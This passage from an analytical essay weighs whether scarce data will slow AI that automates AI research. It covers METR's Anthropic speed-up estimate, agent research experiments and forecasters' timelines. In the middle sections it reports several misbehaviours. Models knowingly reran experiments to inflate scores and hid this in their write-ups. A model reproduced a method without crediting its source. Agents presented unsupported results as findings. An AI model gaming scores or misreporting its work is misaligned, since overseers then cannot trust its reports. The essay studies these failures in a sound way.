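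The other measures vary in quality. Nearly every change to a training recipe would score zero on rediscovering general relativity, so researchers couldn't use that test to choose between two recipes. Unfamiliar games are better because they give partial scores, but models have already reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so someone now has to build a harder test. METR has a similar problem. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

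Wu's objection therefore seems correct about what work humans must do, but it doesn't show that the work is slow. People need months to design a good measure, but a company can then use it in thousands of experiments. The delay depends on how often measures need replacing and whether AI can help write new ones. So far AI hasn't helped much, as METR found when it asked models to design new tests.

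### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

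METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
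| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison that includes the competitors could understate its progress.

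It is also unclear whether the pace changed or the models just made one big jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that, based on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change. Anthropic's unreleased models make that less plausible because their scores continue the faster trend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

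METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7.

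Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although its public wording made it sound lower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. The public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

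Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Readers therefore can't judge how well METR would have detected a shortage of training data.

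METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Developers have the most examples and the best verifiers for these tasks. A doubling on them could occur alongside much slower progress in research taste.

A more indirect estimate starts from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful now that agents can easily write very long programs.

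### Whole projects without human help

A company can double its pace even if AI can't do research by itself. Suppose checkable work takes up 60% of a team's time, and AI does that work six times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The whole job then takes 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5 of the original time, so the team is twice as fast. Even if AI did the checkable work instantly, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast.

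Researchers have started giving agents whole projects to see what AI does with the rest of the job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery that people had recently made. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had finished training too early to know about it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

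Neither model came close. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Assessed generously, this was 35% of SDPO's gain, but the model's method made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that didn't come from the method, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. People therefore had to check all the results by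 hand, which undoes part of the benefit of using AI.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about personas and the other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

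The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality got the highest marks, 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then tested them on small data sets they had put together by hand or generated. They got negative results that the data was too weak to support and presented them as findings.

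Both agents also dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished with time left and had spent less than half of their budget for model use, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They submitted their drafts for AI review dozens of times, and the review agent never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

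Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred way to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the set-up probably didn't cause them. They released what they could of the agents' work so that other experts could judge it.

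Their results look much worse than an earlier success. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that produced a paper good enough to pass the first round of peer review at a conference workshop. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and its developers had entered three papers, one of which scored above the threshold. Three average papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance.

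Peer review is also rather random. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Someone who can generate papers easily can submit many and report only the acceptances.

### Can models tell good research from bad?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement separately from carrying out a project. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and chose the better one in each. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

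The best model's 60% is about 55 correct choices out of 92. Guessing would average 46 and give between 37 and 55 about 95% of the time, so the model scored at the upper end of what guessing would usually produce, and clearly below people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A score slightly below chance on so few pairs could easily be bad luck, but there is no sign that a year of rapid progress in mathematics and programming improved this skill. The labels record experts' opinions rather than how the projects turned out, so some of the models' "mistakes" may have been good choices.

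In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) reports similar weaknesses. Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

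They also ranked their own work above better work by people. This is a problem for a company that wants to train a model to judge research, because a judge with this bias would reward the habits that need correcting.

Poor research taste does more harm when each failed project uses more time and computing power. Suppose every choice is between one good project and one bad one. An expert who picks the good one 77% of the time gets 77 good projects out of 100. A model that picks it 60% of the time has to run about 128 projects to get as many. The extra projects hardly matter if each is a ten-minute experiment, but they matter a great deal if each ties up most of a company's chips for months.

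When a score can replace judgement, AI agents do much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was real research on questions that matter to the companies, but people had already identified the faults and found ways to measure them, and small models allow quick experiments. Kirgis and colleagues list other successes of this kind, including agents that trained a small language model faster than a human baseline.

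### Are examples missing, or something else?

AI does well at the parts of research with many examples and quick scores, and badly at the parts with few examples and slow or disputed results. This fits the sceptics' objection fairly well. But in the tests so far, a shortage of examples has always occurred together with slow or disputed results, so it isn't clear whether the models lack examples, feedback or something else.

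By the time Epoch had finished its first test, newer models had come out that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so Epoch tested those too. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation. However, papers leave out the wrong settings, confusing losses and fixes that came up during the work, so the models may still have lacked examples of how to get a new method to work.

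Some of the failures look more like bad habits than missing knowledge. The agents that searched for lucky scores did so knowingly. The ones that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a list of their papers' faults and most of their budget left, but didn't start again. Reinforcement learning might encourage these habits, since it rewards high-scoring attempts and rarely rewards a model for abandoning a result it already has. Records of researchers changing their minds might correct these habits, but a better scoring rule might also do so.

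The clearest comparison would use four copies of the same model. One would train on complete records of research projects, including abandoned ones. The second would practise by RL on small research projects with measured results and see no human records, the third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. Researchers would then test all four on unpublished questions. If the records made most of the difference, that would mean examples were scarce. If practice worked as well without the records, the model mainly needed feedback, which a company can generate with its own chips. The test would also have to be larger than TASTE, with about 180 pairs for each model, to distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

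A simpler experiment would change only the feedback. Researchers could give agents one of the questions from Kirgis and colleagues twice, once as it stands and once with a numerical target that the original authors had designed. If the agents succeeded only with the target, what they lacked would be a definition of success, as Wu argues. If they failed both times, they would lack something else, such as persistence or the ability to design a fair experiment.

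A company could also create the examples of research taste that nobody has recorded, by running projects in pairs and judging which of each pair turned out better. At $3,000 of model use per project, 1,000 pairs would cost $6 million, plus the cost of chips. If an expert needed three days to judge each result, the judging would take 6,000 days, or a year's work for 25 people. Anthropic could easily afford this. But if each project needed a $50 million training run, the same 1,000 pairs would cost $100 billion, so a model would have to learn its judgement on small projects and apply it to large ones.

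## How much could scarce data slow AI that improves AI?

If AI companies fill enough of these gaps, they may eventually have AI that matches their human researchers and can work on its own successors. Scarce data could slow that work by a constant factor, which would only delay rapid progress. It could instead make each improvement harder to find than the one before, which could prevent rapid progress.

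### When does progress accelerate?

Forecasters use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency rises when a company needs less computing for AI of a given ability. If a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years so far, and the next 1,000 make its software four times as efficient, r is 2.

On fixed hardware, a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. If a step is the time needed for one doubling:

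next step = this step × 2^(1/r) / 2

Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is greater than 1. With r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so every step takes the same time. With r = 2, the work grows only 1.41-fold, so each step takes 71% as long as the one before. With r = 0.5, the work grows fourfold, so each step takes twice as long as the one before.

Forethought's 2025 report estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. If research effort doubled once a year, r would be 2. The report didn't settle on 2, but concluded that efficiency probably grows faster than research effort, which would put r above 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the published estimates of r as very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below.

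The simple formula also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research output, even though they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. If doubling the researchers without adding chips raised output by only 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)), r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Limited computing could therefore prevent a software intelligence explosion even if data were unlimited.

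### Why more data may not be necessary

In his September article for Forethought, Davidson considers the objection that AI has depended on exponential growth in training data and that this growth can't continue. He answers that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data. The forecasts don't assume, he says, that the amount of data grows.

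A sceptic could reply that researchers found those software improvements by running more and more experiments. Davidson agrees that these experiments took more and more chips, but a company can use the same data in every one.

This is a good answer about the quantity of data, but not about its quality. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which better data improved pretraining efficiency more than better models did. So some of what forecasters call software progress has come from better data, and anyone who extends the trend is assuming that data will keep getting better.

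### Making data better than the best human work

So far, developers have mostly improved data by bringing it closer to the quality of the best human work. They filter out weak web pages, hire better-qualified experts and turn complex software into RL environments. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. In each case, the skill already existed in a person or in something people had made.

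Above the ceiling, developers can't hire anyone to write better examples. Davidson expects AI to make them by thinking for longer, a method that AI researchers call iterated distillation and amplification. Suppose a model can write a research plan in a minute, but writes a much better one if it spends an hour comparing alternatives. The developer trains the next model on the hour-long plans until it can write equally good ones in a minute. The new model can then write even better plans by spending an hour on each.

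AlphaZero improved in a similar way, using search instead of long thought. But each example now takes 60 times as much computing, on chips the company could have used for experiments. The method also works only if longer thought produces better plans, which is hard to check in research.

Davidson expects a single slowdown, when AI passes the ceiling. After that, AI has to construct its own data at every stage, so he sees no reason for the disadvantage to keep growing. He adds that the slowdown may be small, because data in many areas is already close to the ceiling and software progress there may not have slowed.

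Progress in mathematics supports his view. Models now prove theorems that no person had proved, and they advanced from the level of a good student to this level faster than they had reached the level of a good student. But in mathematics, a proof checker can identify which of a model's attempts went beyond human work. Models are still worse than experts at choosing between research proposals, so a company can't yet rely on them to identify plans better than human ones.

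### Learning a technique that nobody has written about

The paradigm tax arises because AI is likely to match human researchers overall while remaining worse at some things. Davidson expects AI to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but to need more examples to learn something new. Once it had replaced the methods that people have written about, it could fall back below human level at AI research.

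Davidson argues that having AI write up each invention and train its successor on the write-up would help less than one might expect, because models learn a technique from many varied examples of its use, not from a single paper.

AI could write a large collection of examples quickly. A million documents of 2,000 tokens each would total 2 billion tokens, a five-thousandth of the synthetic text the K2 Team generated for its models. But the documents would have to be accurate about when the technique fails and how to fix it, which somebody has to find out by running experiments. Any delay is therefore more likely to come from the experiments than from the writing.

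In Epoch AI's test, even a model given the paper on a new training technique couldn't match the paper's results. This suggests that scarce data does slow AI that improves AI, though missing examples may not have been the only cause of the failure.

Companies could avoid this delay by staying with techniques that AI can already use well. Davidson points out that this would also slow progress, because they would miss some of the best new ideas.

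### Does the disadvantage grow?

Davidson suggests that these problems might make every step take 50% longer, but argues that progress would still accelerate. To see why, suppose r is about 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, so the steps last 12, 8.4, 5.9 months and so on. The total approaches 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months. No real process could fit in endless doublings, but the totals allow a comparison:

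| How much longer data problems make each step | First four steps, in months | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|
| No longer | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 | 40 |
| 1.5 times, for the first three steps only | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 4.1 | 53 |
| 1.5 times, at every step | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2 | 60 |
| 1.5 times, growing 1.5-fold per step until the third, then constant | 18, 18.9, 19.8, 13.9 | 103 |
| 1.5 times, growing 1.2-fold at every step | 18, 15.1, 12.7, 10.7 | 113 |
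| 1.5 times, growing 1.5-fold at every step | 18, 18.9, 19.8, 20.8 | No limit |

Davidson is right that a constant disadvantage doesn't stop the acceleration. The total becomes 60 months instead of 40, but each step is still 30% shorter than the one before. If the disadvantage grows by about 1.43-fold or more at each step, the steps stop getting shorter and the acceleration ends. With 1.5-fold growth, for example, each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last.

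There are good reasons to expect the paradigm tax to stop growing. Once human writing about AI has become completely irrelevant, a further change of paradigm can't make it any less useful. Better learning methods would also reduce the tax, and Davidson expects it to disappear once AI can master a new idea from as little material as a person needs. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games show some progress toward this, although a new way of training models is far more complicated than a puzzle game.

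The cost of checking data is more worrying, because AI hasn't yet helped much with designing tests. If each generation of AI needed tests that were much harder to build, and AI didn't get better at building them, the disadvantage would keep growing. But during a software intelligence explosion, the people who build tests would have far more help from AI than they do now.

So a constant disadvantage, or one that grows for a while and then levels off, seems more likely than one that grows without end. But nobody has measured it over several steps. The table also shows that a temporary increase could cause a long delay without permanently ending the acceleration. In the fourth case, the steps get shorter again after the third step, but the total time is still 2.6 times as long as without data problems.

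Researchers could start checking now whether the handicap from scarce data is growing. Each year they could test the newest models on techniques published after their training ended and on older techniques of similar difficulty. If the gap in results widened from year to year, Davidson's assumption would look doubtful.

### What if the gains from data run out?

The more serious objection is that data problems might lower r itself. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few recent algorithmic changes have had a large effect, and that better data has mattered far more than most of them. The main exceptions are RL with automatic checks and an extra stage between pretraining and later training, but Millidge writes that even those depend heavily on their data sets.

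If most progress came from data, it could slow when the easy improvements run out. Patel and Han raised this possibility for pretraining. In their experiment, data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain, measured in doublings. If gains from data stopped and other gains continued at the same rate, an r of 2 would fall to about 0.7, and progress on fixed hardware would no longer accelerate.

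This is close to a worst case, because researchers who had worked on data would move to other problems, and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the result shows why it matters whether better data runs out or only becomes more expensive.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Patel and Han that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. They could train small models on differently filtered text, keep the filters that worked and try again. Pretraining data might improve much faster once AI does the research.

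Greenblatt's reply shows how AI could find improvements faster, but not how many are left. Suppose better filtering could still improve efficiency 12-fold. At the historical rate of about 1.5-fold a year, those gains would take about six years to find. AI that searched ten times as fast would find them in about seven months, and further progress would then have to come from another source. Seven months could still be enough time for AI to find a better learning algorithm, which would keep progress going.

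Others doubt that AI could search so well. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, argues that research on data depends on examining examples, building intuition and sometimes acting on a hunch. In one project, a small synthetic data set meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this a lucky find rather than something one could reach by steadily improving a score.

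The example partly supports Greenblatt, though. An automated system that tested every new data set on many benchmarks would have detected the improvement in mathematics even if no one expected it. Choosing which unusual data sets to make would be harder for such a system.

### Does better data require more experts?

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt and Patel discussed another possible shortage, that of expert human judgement. Patel thought that such judgement, recorded in demonstrations and RL environments, explained much of AI's improvement since GPT-3. If so, AI would need a replacement for human experts once it had surpassed them.

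Greenblatt thought that having only a quarter as much expert-made data wouldn't have made a huge difference to AI research. In Greenblatt's view, RL environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned what to build and AI did much of the building. Greenblatt also guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data.

Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. This is a fair objection, because a small expense can still be essential. But it doesn't show that companies need ever more expert data, just as the oil example doesn't show that doubling the oil supply would double the size of the economy.

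To help settle the question, Greenblatt proposed that a company take two copies of the same pretrained model and train one further with current methods and very little expert data, and the other with 2024 methods and a great deal of expert data. Greenblatt expects the current methods to do quite well. If they did, a shortage of experts would be a smaller problem than Patel feared, although developers might have relied on lessons from expert data to develop the current methods.

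### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, a common network design for language models before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

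Gundlach and colleagues estimated that two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured in doublings. One was the switch to the transformer, and the other was the better balance between model size and data that came with the Chinchilla scaling law. Most of the other changes they tested gave small benefits that didn't depend on the size of the run. The estimate relies on a great deal of extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used around 100,000 times less computing than the runs the paper applies them to.

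If such changes drove past progress, a forecast for fixed hardware could be too high. In an example Davidson gives with invented numbers, a new network design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that invents the design and then buys many more chips will eventually measure a fourfold improvement. During a software intelligence explosion, with its hardware fixed, the company would get an improvement closer to 1.1-fold.

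Davidson counts this as a limit on computing, because a company with unlimited data would still face it. Extra data doesn't let a company with fixed computing carry out a larger run. It's easy to confuse this with a limit on data because larger runs usually use more data too.

In his September article, Davidson thought that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, which he considered a plausible way for a software intelligence explosion to fail. By November he was less worried. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the size of the error depends on how companies measure their progress.

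Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to do equally well. The company would measure a 3.3-fold improvement in efficiency. But it trained its 2025 model with only 10^25 operations, so some of the improvement comes from the larger run. To remove that part, it could train another model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the improvement at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

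Measured in doublings, 2.5-fold is about three-quarters of 3.3-fold, so an estimated r of 2 would fall to about 1.5 and progress would still accelerate. Progress would not accelerate if the estimate were 1.2, because r would fall to about 0.9. Davidson says all his numbers are invented and asks companies to publish the real ones.

He also guesses that companies compare models only a few months apart, which keeps the error small. Estimates that cover a longer period would need a larger correction. One figure in Forethought's 2025 report came from an analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023, a period that included the switch to the transformer and an enormous increase in computing. The November argument therefore supports forecasts based on companies' recent internal measurements more than it supports the older public estimates.

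### Delay before and after AI matches human researchers

Davidson expects data to cause a longer delay before AI matches human researchers than after. He thinks the delay before that point could be significant, depending on how well RL generalises and how hard it is to collect data on the many different tasks in AI research. He would be surprised if data problems after that point made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

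A twofold slowdown can be a short delay if the process is fast. Suppose that without data problems, AI would match human researchers in two years and the explosion would then take one year. Doubling the length of the explosion would add one year. If a company first had to spend three years making data for skills that nobody had recorded, that would add three years, even though it had no effect on r.

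AI's existing contribution to research would shorten both delays. METR's assessment implies that AI multiplies Anthropic's speed by about 1.7, so work that would once have taken four years takes about 2.4. If gaps in the data made it take 50% longer, it would take about 3.5 years, still less than the original four. This assumes the speed-up extends to the work that is still missing, but METR measured it on well-specified tasks.

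Greenblatt thinks decisions about large experiments are the hardest part of AI research to learn, because a company gets only a few attempts. A company can get more practice by working with smaller models, and Greenblatt thinks companies already do this to some extent, accepting a weaker final model in return for faster research.

Some of the missing skills are easier to practise than they seem. According to Patel, several large training runs are rumoured to have failed because of subtle bugs that few people could have found. Greenblatt suggests putting a bug into a working training program, asking a model to find it, and checking its answer against the known bug. A company could make thousands of such tasks without waiting for a large run to fail. Tasks that train a model to decide which large run to attempt would be harder to make.

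These examples suggest that scarce data is more likely to delay automating the last part of the job, such as choosing large experiments, than automating all of it. But that last part could take a long time to automate, and until then it limits how much faster the whole job can go.

### Where forecasters stand

Forecasts changed a lot during 2026, and forecasters still disagree by more than a decade:

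| Forecaster | AI that can do all AI research | AI better than experts in every field |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August | Around 2030 or 2031 | Around 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November | Probably 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November | Within a couple of years | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November | No separate date | About 20% chance before 2029 |

The definitions differ somewhat, so small differences between the dates don't mean much. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

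*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, but its median dates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%.

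Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because models were completing longer programming tasks than the forecasters had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

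The large change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also put the speed-up from AI at about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

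Lifland and colleagues reached this forecast by several methods. Extrapolating the growth in how much AI speeds up employees' work gives mid-2028. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does gives late 2027. Their own model, restricted to versions that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

Scarce data affects these forecasts mainly through past trends. If a lack of examples has slowed AI research so far, the trends include that effect. But they would not reflect a shortage that starts later, for example when AI has to produce better data than any human expert could.

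They may also overestimate AI's research taste. In the median case, the restricted version of the AI Futures Project's model predicts that AI will match a median researcher's taste by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with AI models' poor results in the TASTE experiment. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research mainly through programming and quick experiments, that speedup is weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of a researcher's work.

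Patel changed his mind more directly about data. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he expected both computing and expert data to limit progress. In November, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He was impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics and by the evidence that it was already speeding up AI research.

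He still thinks data has driven much of AI's progress. But if machine-learning researchers can improve data without outside experts, as Patel argued in reply to Wu, AI that can do the researchers' work can improve it too. This is a good reason to worry less about pretraining data, but a weaker reason to expect AI to acquire research taste, which the experiment with Han didn't test.

Erdil is more doubtful about the feedback loop itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he described a software intelligence explosion as rapid progress with fixed computing and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. He thinks there is too little evidence that the loop would continue for long enough, and gives such an explosion a 10–20% chance in the next three years. He doesn't say how much of his doubt comes from data and how much from computing.

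Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He expects AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. That could well happen if the acceleration gets far enough to produce a better learning algorithm, but his prediction doesn't address Erdil's doubt about whether it would get that far.

Their disagreement about data may become easier to judge in 2027, when Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, an online game shop. Beating the games after years of simulated practice would provide little evidence about sample efficiency. But if AI could master a long, unfamiliar game in about as many hours as a person needs, it would have overcome one of the main weaknesses behind the paradigm tax, at least for games.

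## Would gains in AI research carry over to slower sciences and engineering?

An AI that could do all of AI research would still have to learn medicine, drone design and chip-making. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that it couldn't learn them from inside a data centre.

Reed observes that models get good at what they practise. Mechanize says each of its RL environments takes one engineer about a week and is meant to fix one failure in a frontier model. If skills come one at a time, getting better at AI research won't make a model a good doctor. Reed wrote this in May, before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggested that models can now pick up at least some small tasks very quickly.

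For most work, models have little to practise on. The internet contains a lot of writing about how to run a company, for example, but hardly any decision-by-decision records of somebody doing it. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion, which Claude doesn't play very well even though it has read plenty of strategy advice and can write more. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching models to program as well as they do now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work (ten billion hours is a year of full-time work for five million people).

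Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because some of the missing information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether diners will like a new restaurant until it opens. Reed has the same trouble in Twilight Imperium, a board game of about 12 hours, where weeks of planning are useless after about five minutes because the other players don't behave as expected.

An isolated company therefore couldn't tell whether its AI was really improving, because it would have to rely on its own tests. The AI might get better at running a simulated restaurant but not a real one. Protein researchers already have this problem. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* warns that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a model is more useful in practice.

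This is a bigger problem for a more isolated company. AI companies learn of many failures through customers' corrections and complaints. But a customer who takes a model's business advice rarely reports a year later how it turned out.

### When there is no relevant data at all

The usual reply to worries about data is that AI will learn to need less of it. Reed answers that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency is useless if the amount of relevant data is zero. A simple formula shows when this is true:

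days of collection = N / (k × examples per day)

AI methods that need less data would shorten the time spent collecting it, but they would still need some. Suppose today's methods would need results from 10,000 flights to learn which drone designs survive enemy jamming, and an army makes 100 flights a day. If the army shares its results, collecting enough would take 100 days for today's methods and one day for a method that needs a hundredth as much data. If the army shares nothing, neither method can learn which designs survive.

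So Reed is right about AI that gets no results from the real world. But once real results start to arrive, a more sample-efficient AI needs them for much less time. The AI also rarely starts with no relevant data, since textbooks explain radio and flight. A human engineer who has never been near a front line starts with the same textbooks, and needs some reports and test flights to become useful. The disagreement is about how few real examples a good learner could manage with.

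### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Davidson's case in his Forethought article rests on the claim that learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. His examples are AlphaZero, the transformer and the human brain.

AlphaZero's three board games were alike in having exact rules and cheap simulation, and DeepMind used a different system for StarCraft II.

The transformer now works for images, sound and robot control as well as text, but at first it needed more data to learn from images than networks designed for them did. In 2020, Google researchers found that a transformer trained on about 1.3 million labelled images did slightly worse than older image networks of similar size. It overtook them only when trained on much larger collections, of up to 300 million images. The older networks had built-in assumptions about images, while the transformer had to learn these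 patterns from the data.

The human brain is the best of the three examples. It evolved among hunters and gatherers, and people now use it for string theory. Accountancy and law are weaker evidence, because people invented them and presumably kept the versions that human minds could learn. But proteins and silicon weren't shaped to suit human minds, and people have learned to work with them too.

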